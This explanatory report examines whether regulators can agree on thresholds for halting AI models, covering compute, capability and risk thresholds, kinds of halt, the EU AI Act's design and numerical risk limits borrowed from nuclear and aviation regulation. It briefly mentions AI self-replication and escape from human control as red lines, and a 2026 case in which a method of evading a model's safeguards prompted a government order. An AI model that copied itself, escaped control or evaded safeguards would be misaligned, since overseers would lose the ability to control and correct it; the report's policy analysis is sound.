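# Common risk thresholds for AI: whether regulators can agree on when a model must be halted

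## What a threshold for halting an AI model consists of

Lawmakers, diplomats and AI companies have all declared that some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are unacceptable. A threshold for halting a model would turn that declaration into a rule by fixing in advance the point at which somebody has to stop the model. Before a regulator in Brussels and a regulator in Washington could both order a stop to the same model, each would need to know what harm the rule covers, how much of it is too much, which test shows that the model has reached that point, and whether the law allows such an order. They would also have to mean the same thing by "stop", which can refer to at least six different measures.

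In Brussels the regulator would be the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The Office's authority comes from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and came into force on 1 August 2024. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties for the developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the Office could not enforce the duties in the year between. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

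The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law stops dangerous technologies, describes how the Commerce Department used an export-control order against two models in June 2026. Both belonged to Anthropic, one of the few developers ("providers" in EU law) that build the most capable systems. Others include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

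### Four kinds of threshold

*Article 3* of the Act (European Commission edition) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, but doesn't specify how to combine them. A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-10,000 chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet a regulator might well tolerate one and forbid the other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators in other industries who limit deaths more often set several pairs of probability and severity than a single figure.

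For the thresholds themselves, the most convenient vocabulary is a table that Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, gave to 166 experts before asking for their opinions. It separates four kinds according to what each one counts:

- A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) spent on training. The EU, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.
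- A capability threshold is something a model can do, paired with the safeguards that the developer must then have. For example: if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the developer may not release it without reliable filters against such requests.
- A risk threshold is a probability and a severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.
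- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024, for instance, that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and help.

A threshold can be based on training compute, capability or risk. Each is closer to the actual harm than the one before, and harder to measure. A developer can count operations before training finishes, but the count is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Capabilities can be tested and are a better guide to danger. A risk estimate would be the best guide, but nobody can yet produce a reliable one, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps the ways a model could cause harm,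 and finally works out at which capability the risk would exceed the limit. That capability becomes the working threshold.

Most of these thresholds do not halt a model by themselves. Schuett and colleagues define a threshold as a point above which additional mitigations become necessary, and a mitigation can be as mild as better security or another round of tests. A developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on extra duties, while one that crosses a capability threshold has to stop only if it lacks the matching safeguards. A developer that crosses a red line must stop regardless of its safeguards.

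People use these terms differently, which causes confusion when they compare policies. Schuett and colleagues warn readers of their table that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for the capability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it, and that "red line" has no universally accepted definition. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that, as Koessler and colleagues note, described capabilities. Other writers have used "risk threshold" for the boundaries between the AI Act's risk categories, which contain no probabilities. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, under the Act's top category, "unacceptable risk". A general-purpose model does not fall into this category merely by being powerful.

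### What a halt stops

Here, a halt is any stop that an authority forces on a developer or that a developer imposes on itself. The six main kinds differ greatly in what keeps running.

| Kind of halt | What ceases | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Work on a new or stronger model | Use of every model already released |
| Withholding release | The model's arrival on the market | Use and further training inside the company |
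| Restricting access | Use by certain people, countries or for certain tasks | Everyone else's use |
| Withdrawing from the market | New supply | Use by customers who already have the model |
| Recalling | Use by customers who already have it | Copies that the developer cannot reach |
| Switching off | The running of the model on particular machines | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of actions already taken |

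Which kind of halt would help depends on where the danger lies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training, on post-training (the later stage that shapes a trained model's behaviour) and on inference (running the finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, pausing training does nothing about it, so the halt has to apply to inference. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, makes finer distinctions. It would require developers to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut a system down. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) had already recommended that developers be able to quickly cut off a deployed model for some or all users, and for some or all of its functions.

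An order for one kind of halt can also produce another. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to restrict access to its models by barring foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everybody. "Pause" is also used loosely. According to Perez, OpenAI paused some internal activities with a model called Astra in August 2026 because they did not meet its strengthened security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued development.

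Switching off a model is less final for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The agent's program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. Perez points out that if the model's developer cuts the model off, other systems may still carry out instructions the agent has already issued, and the cutoff does not reverse payments or recall messages already sent.

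EU law gives two of the six kinds precise meanings. In *Article 3*, withdrawal is any measure meant to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products. *Article 93*, which lets the European Commission act against general-purpose models, uses the same two words for models, but Article 3 doesn't define them for that case. The gap hardly matters while a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw and recall it at the same time by cutting off access.

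A recall is hard to carry out once people can download the model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published the weights of some of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and pass on a copy. There is nothing to return, since the developer still has the original, and the developer cannot disable a copy on a stranger's machine. The legal definition of a recall depends on what a measure *aims* to achieve, so a developer might arguably satisfy a recall order by deleting the download page and asking users to stop, even if thousands of copies were still running. An order to the hubs that host such files, such as Hugging Face, the best known, would at least prevent new downloads from them. Perez found no instrument addressed to those hubs.

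A model with downloadable weights can be fully halted only before its release, so the developer has to test it against the threshold by then. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were notably divided on whether open models should have thresholds of their own.

### The chain from harm to restart

A halting rule needs seven parts: a defined harm, a metric, a level on that metric, a measurement, a decision-maker, a legal power, and a condition for restarting. An invented rule might read: *To prevent biological attacks, if a model enables people without training in biology to complete more than 30 per cent of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, in a trial run by a government laboratory, the AI Office shall order the developer under Article 93 to withdraw it, until a repeat of the trial gives a result below 10 per cent.* The harm is a biological attack, the metric is the share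 of steps completed, and the level is 30 per cent. If a rule lacks any of the seven parts, someone has to improvise it during a crisis.

Perez asks four questions about any rule for stopping a technology: what can technically be interrupted, who may order the interruption, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The evidence question is worth splitting into metric, level and measurement, because regulators can agree on one of these and disagree on another.

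Regulators can disagree first about which harms should count. The large-scale harms that the EU now polices include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people and damage to their fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The American order of June 2026 cited national-security authorities, which would be an odd basis for halting a model that manipulates consumers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) would cover more harms than either, including large-scale discrimination and economic loss, and criticises developers' frameworks for concentrating on catastrophic misuse.

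No metric captures a harm completely. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it matches the danger that prompted it. The worry is "self-improvement", but any AI system that helps to optimise a compiler could count as improving itself. A metric may also become outdated, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as updating its threshold value.

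For a while, the EU and the United States both used training compute to decide which models were subject to certain duties, though neither required anyone to stop at its threshold. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its own at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been subject to the European duties but not the American ones.

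Two regulators that agree on the harm, metric and level could still get different results if they assess risk by different methods. EU and Californian rules both call for assessments of large-scale risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rules leave the method largely undefined. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" methods, and there is no consensus on what those are.

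One developer's criterion, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is specific but incomplete. The company will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal benchmark. The rule specifies a harm, a metric, a level and a measurement, with the company as judge, and is more specific than most of what governments have written. But the review found no process for withdrawing a deployed model and no threshold for stopping development. The company also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals.

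Perez finds that even where a law names a threshold, it often leaves the regulated company to decide whether it has crossed it. The legal power to halt a model varies even more between jurisdictions. Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the article does not mention a pause in training. Perez found no American law specific to AI that lets an authority halt a system in operation, so a US official who accepted every European finding might still have to use a power from another field of law, as the Commerce Department did.

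Lawmakers have neglected the rules for restarting a model more than any other part of a threshold. Perez examined forty laws, standards, international texts and company frameworks, and found seven with a binding requirement to stop something. None fully specified when operation may resume. In the June 2026 case, Anthropic regained permission in stages, ending on 1 July, after it had trained a filter against the method of evading safeguards that had alarmed the government. The original order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set that condition.

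This last link matters even when regulators act together. The European Commission and the US Commerce Department could halt the same model on the same day, one because of manipulation and the other because of cyberattacks, without having agreed on a harm, a metric or a level. Each would then require a different repair, and a filter that satisfied the Commerce Department might not persuade the Commission to lift its order.

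## How the AI Act came to define unacceptable risk by use and by computing power

The AI Act sets neither a maximum probability of harm nor a capability at which a model must be halted. It instead bans certain uses, which keeps products off the market without measuring how dangerous they are. It also sets a threshold for computing power. Developers can measure this, but crossing the threshold doesn't require them to halt a model. The Act has both rules because the European Commission designed it in 2021 for products with a known purpose, and lawmakers had to fit general-purpose models into that design two years later.

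### A list of forbidden uses

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to sort AI systems by what people use them for. The proposal would add no duties for most systems, such as spam filters. Companies with chatbots, which were "limited risk", would mainly have to tell people that they were talking to a machine. Before selling "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, developers would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Article 5 would ban all systems in the top tier, "unacceptable risk".

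The Act assigns a system to a risk tier by its purpose, so nobody has to measure the system's capabilities to classify it. Crude software that scores citizens' social behaviour can be banned, while a far more capable program falls in the lowest tier if it only filters spam. Article 5 comes closest to setting a level of danger in its ban on manipulation, which covers techniques "reasonably likely" to cause "significant harm" but gives no figure for either.

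The 2021 list had four entries. Three drew little opposition in principle: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, and social scoring by public authorities. Most of the disagreement was about the fourth, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means comparing the faces of passers-by with a database while the camera is running. The Commission wanted to ban it except for searching for victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of crimes that carry at least three years in prison.

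The EU's data-protection authorities thought these exceptions far too wide and called for a general ban. National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, wanted wider exceptions for their police. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 instead banned real-time identification outright, for both police and private companies, and allowed searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission.

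They settled in December 2023, when Parliament accepted that police could use the technology and the governments in return accepted several new bans, including bans on untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The final Article 5, in the copy of the Act held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, keeps the three exceptions but narrows them. A suspect's alleged crime must be on a list annexed to the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. Each country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

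The negotiators bargained over the purposes for which police could use live facial recognition, the crimes that would justify it and who had to authorise it. The four-year sentence threshold measures how serious the suspected crime is. Article 5 sets no maximum rate of false matches, although a laboratory could test whether a system met one. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in a hundred is therefore subject to the same conditions under the article as one that wrongly flags one in a million.

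Lawmakers extended the list in 2026 through an amending law (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission had not proposed it. The Council introduced it in March 2026 with "nudifier apps" in mind, and Parliament put forward an equivalent ban at the same time (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

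This ban needed more careful drafting than the older ones because an ordinary image generator can also make such pictures. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make them. It also may not sell a system that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such pictures from it without significant technical modification. The second test works like a capability threshold but sets no number, so a regulator will have to decide how many attempts in a thousand may get past a filter before the safeguards are no longer "reasonable and adequate".

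The EU may still produce a general method for such decisions. In its 2026 review of the banned list, which was then five years old, the European Commission noted that the AI Office should develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating levels of risk.

### How general-purpose models broke the design

A law that sorts products by purpose is hard to apply to one with no particular purpose. A company that trains a large language model doesn't know whether its customers will use it to write advertisements or to rank job applicants. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), the Act originally put the main responsibility on the providers of finished systems, but the arrival of models such as ChatGPT led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules for the models themselves.

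Large developers preferred the original arrangement. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* later published, OpenAI argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even if others could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had also argued that whoever chose the high-risk use should bear the heaviest duties.

The Council agreed on its text in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but it left the Commission to decide later which duties would apply and how. A developer could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

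Parliament went much further when it voted in June 2023. It created a category of "foundation models" and put duties on their developers regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data, and register each model in an EU database. The basic duties would have been the same for a start-up as for OpenAI.

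Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise that would divide models into tiers, with stricter rules for the most powerful. The negotiators then had to decide where to draw the line between tiers, which neither the Council's text nor Parliament's had required. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), talks made progress until November, when Germany, France and Italy opposed comprehensive regulation under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

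In a joint paper, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which draws on a Reuters report. Developers would publish technical data sheets listing a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, so it is unclear in what sense the self-regulation would have been mandatory.

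Germany, France and Italy argued that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. The 2021 proposal followed the same logic, which works well enough for job applications, where an employer chooses the use and can answer for it. It works badly for cyberattacks, because criminals don't submit their software for assessment and the developer is often the only company able to test for the danger and reduce it. The governments also had national firms to consider, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government in a letter that an Act weakened by leaving out those models would be a historic failure.

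Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and respect copyright law. Developers whose models carried "systemic risk" would also have to test them and reduce the risks. France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but they did get a voluntary Code of Practice that developers could use to show compliance. They also got a threshold for systemic risk so high that hardly any existing model exceeded it.

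### From "systemic risk" to 10^25 operations

The European Commission's edition of Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. Like Article 5, the definition specifies no probability or quantity of harm.

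High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is a ranking, and a ranking behaves oddly as a safety rule. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one, yet it may no longer match the most advanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects, in my view rightly,

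 that this wording implies that only frontier models can cause systemic risk. A mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users could do so too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) accepts that lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate only some models, such as sparing small firms, but would state that choice separately from the definition of the risk. It also criticises the requirement of an impact on the EU market as a leftover from financial regulation, where the term originated.

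Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which a company can check. The aim was to catch the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were building, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

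A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
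|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Far below |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The smallest model is an example from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The models with 15 and 15.6 trillion tokens match two that Meta released in 2024. The remaining row is hypothetical and shows how arbitrary the line's exact position is. With 23 trillion tokens, the same model would be below the line, yet few people would say that the last trillion tokens make a model dangerous.

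A second method estimates compute from the chips used. PPC Land reports another example, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That comes to about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half of an H100's peak. Someone who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can therefore estimate the compute without seeing the model.

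The count includes the main training run, the making of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, according to Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act. Lawmakers regarded 10^25 as an "initial" figure, which the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability, according to the copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments fail, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with this classification.

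The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The criteria also include reach, and a high impact is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

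Designation matters most for specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, even though it was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The argument requires counting ESM3 as general-purpose, which is debatable, but ESM3 is a fair example of a model whose possible dangers have little to do with its size.

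The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, according to the European Commission's guidance on complaints. None of these duties requires the developer to halt the model, and the developer needs no permit to continue training or to release it. Reaching 10^25 operations is also not grounds for an order under Article 93.

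### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is currently the best metric for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. By the time a developer reserves the chips, it knows roughly how much compute it will use, even though there is no model to evaluate yet. A separate study for the Commission with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), proposes notification at that point, when the developer commits resources to the main training run.

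*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, like the other jurisdictions it examines, relies on compute figures reported by developers and has no independent technical means of checking them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. A developer could also stay below a threshold by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

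Critics doubt the correlation itself. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which builds on a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that compute is a poor guide to capability because other factors also affect what a model can do, and that capability is a poor guide to risk. Cohere builds language models, so it has a stake in where the threshold is set, but its first point is hard to dispute. If better data or algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with half the operations, a model that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold can fall below it.

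The threshold also excludes computation used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems when it is given more computation per answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the Act attaches no obligation to this use of compute. If two companies ran the same model and one used a thousand times more computation per question, the amount counted toward the threshold would be the same for both.

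*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers divided over compute thresholds. Some favour well-designed ones, some oppose them, and others would use them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk. Like Koessler and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends using compute only as a filter. A crude filter is tolerable when a false alarm means some tests and paperwork for a developer, but it would be much harder to defend if a false alarm took a harmless model off the market. The critics' evidence is therefore stronger against a compute threshold for halting models than against the EU's existing threshold.

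Another complaint is that the Act does not weigh benefits. Its definition of risk covers only harm, and Article 51 does not let a developer argue that a model's benefits to drug discovery outweigh its help to criminals. Lawmakers did weigh benefits in Article 5, when they decided that finding an abducted child justifies scanning a crowd, but they did it once and for everybody. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) summarises a critique by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who considers the Act's risk categories predefined and inflexible. Weighing harms and benefits case by case would be more flexible but would give companies less certainty, since they couldn't look up the outcome in advance as they can with a banned use.

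### What the negotiators postponed

Governments and Parliament could agree to ban uses that most of them found repugnant, to set a threshold of computing power that developers can calculate, and to adopt a procedure with deadlines, all without having to agree on how much harm is tolerable. They left the harder questions to the Commission, and the first to come up again was the computing threshold.

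Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Whether the threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch a dangerous ability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach that ability with less compute. If it is meant to catch only the leading models, it should rise as everyone's training runs grow. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second purpose, and the list of harms in the definition of systemic risk gives some support to the first.

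So far the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal, presumably an easier one than Article 52 already offers. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory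 threshold a looming test* (2026). The Omnibus amendments did not change Article 51, and the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The drafters also postponed deciding how to measure capabilities. Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but names none. A study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from several general tests, such as GPQA-diamond (hard science questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks), into one measure. A model would count as high-impact if it scored well enough compared with a reference model, which the authority would choose on legal, policy and risk grounds. The study recommends updating the method every six months. The combined score would measure general ability, but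 it would not directly test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study in the same collection, proposes measuring how widely people use a model. That would catch harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users even when the model is unremarkable. But reach is known only after release, so it can't help decide whether to release a model.

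The negotiators did not set an acceptable level of systemic risk. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system meets such a limit. The scholar Carey, cited in *Beyond Training*, criticizes the Act for delegating much of the work of defining risk to private companies. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

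## How much risk is too much

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long had numerical limits on how much risk may remain once every safeguard is in place. The AI Act sets no such limit. AI regulators could easily set one, but they would struggle to tell whether a model exceeded it, because estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than those in nuclear power and aviation.

### Limits in older industries

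The best-known scheme is British and has two thresholds. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, explained it in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still applies it. According to the ONR figures that Koessler and colleagues report, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

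ALARP is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose a filter costs £1 million and would prevent harm worth £800,000. An ordinary test would reject it. Under ALARP the operator may refuse it only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, and a cost 25 per cent higher than the benefit hardly qualifies. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* has an appendix on such calculations. Critics say the principle is vague and stifles innovation, but it has spread to shipping and aerospace. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* applies it even to rocket launches, a young industry in Britain. Under that guidance, a risk in the middle band counts as acceptable only after a clear demonstration that doing more is not reasonably practicable.

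US aviation rules limit the failure rate of the aircraft. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. To apply this figure to AI, a regulator would need another unit to replace the flight-hour. A limit per answer would be a poor choice, because a chatbot that gave a billion answers a day could cause a catastrophe every day and still comply.

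The table gives some of the levels that Koessler and colleagues collected, with the Dutch ones worked out from a formula.

| Activity | Harm | Level |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
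| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear plants | Accident with 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion a year |

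Regulators mostly agree about the risk to one person, and many use the same figure of 1 in a million a year. They disagree widely about disasters. The British threshold for an unacceptable risk of 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times higher than the Swiss one. The two thresholds cover different activities, which may justify part of the gap but probably not all of it.

The disagreement matters for AI because a limit on the risk to individuals would not be enough. Most of a reactor's risk falls on the limited number of people who live near it, but a widely used AI model could affect everybody. If each of 8 billion people bore a "broadly acceptable" risk of 1 in a million a year, 8,000 people would be expected to die each year. An AI regulator would therefore also need a limit for disasters, and there is no agreed figure to copy.

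It would also have to decide whether one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. Dutch nuclear regulators think it is. Their formula allows an accident with 10 × N deaths a yearly probability of 10^-5 / N^2, so when the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. At that limit, the expected number of deaths falls from 0.0001 a year for a ten-death accident to 0.000001 a year for a thousand-death accident.

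How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. AI developers usually judge each danger separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers' policies often don't explain how to combine the separate risks into an overall judgment of the model. A developer with ten equal limits could stay just under each one and still run almost ten times the risk that any one of them permits.

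### What the limits rest on

Aviation regulators can check their estimates against a long record of flights and accidents, but nuclear regulators have seen few serious accidents, so they need another method. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve, whose frequency can be learned without a reactor accident. They then estimated a probability for each failure and combined them.

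So a lack of past catastrophes does not by itself rule out a numerical limit for AI. But the method needs a fairly complete list of the ways things can go wrong. Engineers can write one for a reactor because its parts have known functions. Jackson and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings, doesn't meet this condition. Much of the danger also comes from people who mean to do harm and, unlike reactor parts, look for the weakest point to attack.

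Information about AI risk is also split between developers and governments. A developer knows what its model can do and how customers use it, while governments have the intelligence on how many groups want to build a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues list this split as one reason risk estimates are unreliable.

Finally, regulators set the older limits. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A US nuclear regulator can also confine its calculation of disaster risk to people within 50 miles of a plant. But an AI model can cause harm in any country, including countries whose regulators had no say in the limit.

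### How to justify a number

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators have set an acceptable level of risk. The first is to look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. This works best for risks that people choose and benefit from, as drivers do. But the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped cause it.

Most regulators seem to have copied a risk level from another industry or country. This is quick, and it can be sensible when the two activities bring similar benefits. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear plants with coal plants, their main rival for generating electricity, but AI has no such obvious rival. Copying also spreads any mistake in the original figure. The Swiss and British levels differ, so they can't both be right for AI.

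Few regulators have set an acceptable level of risk by weighing costs and benefits. Shipping regulators came closest when they calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Revenue would be a bad measure for AI, because a scientific discovery made with a model can be worth far more to the public than to the company that sold the model. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to price. Koessler and colleagues see the same difficulties but think regulators may need the method anyway, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

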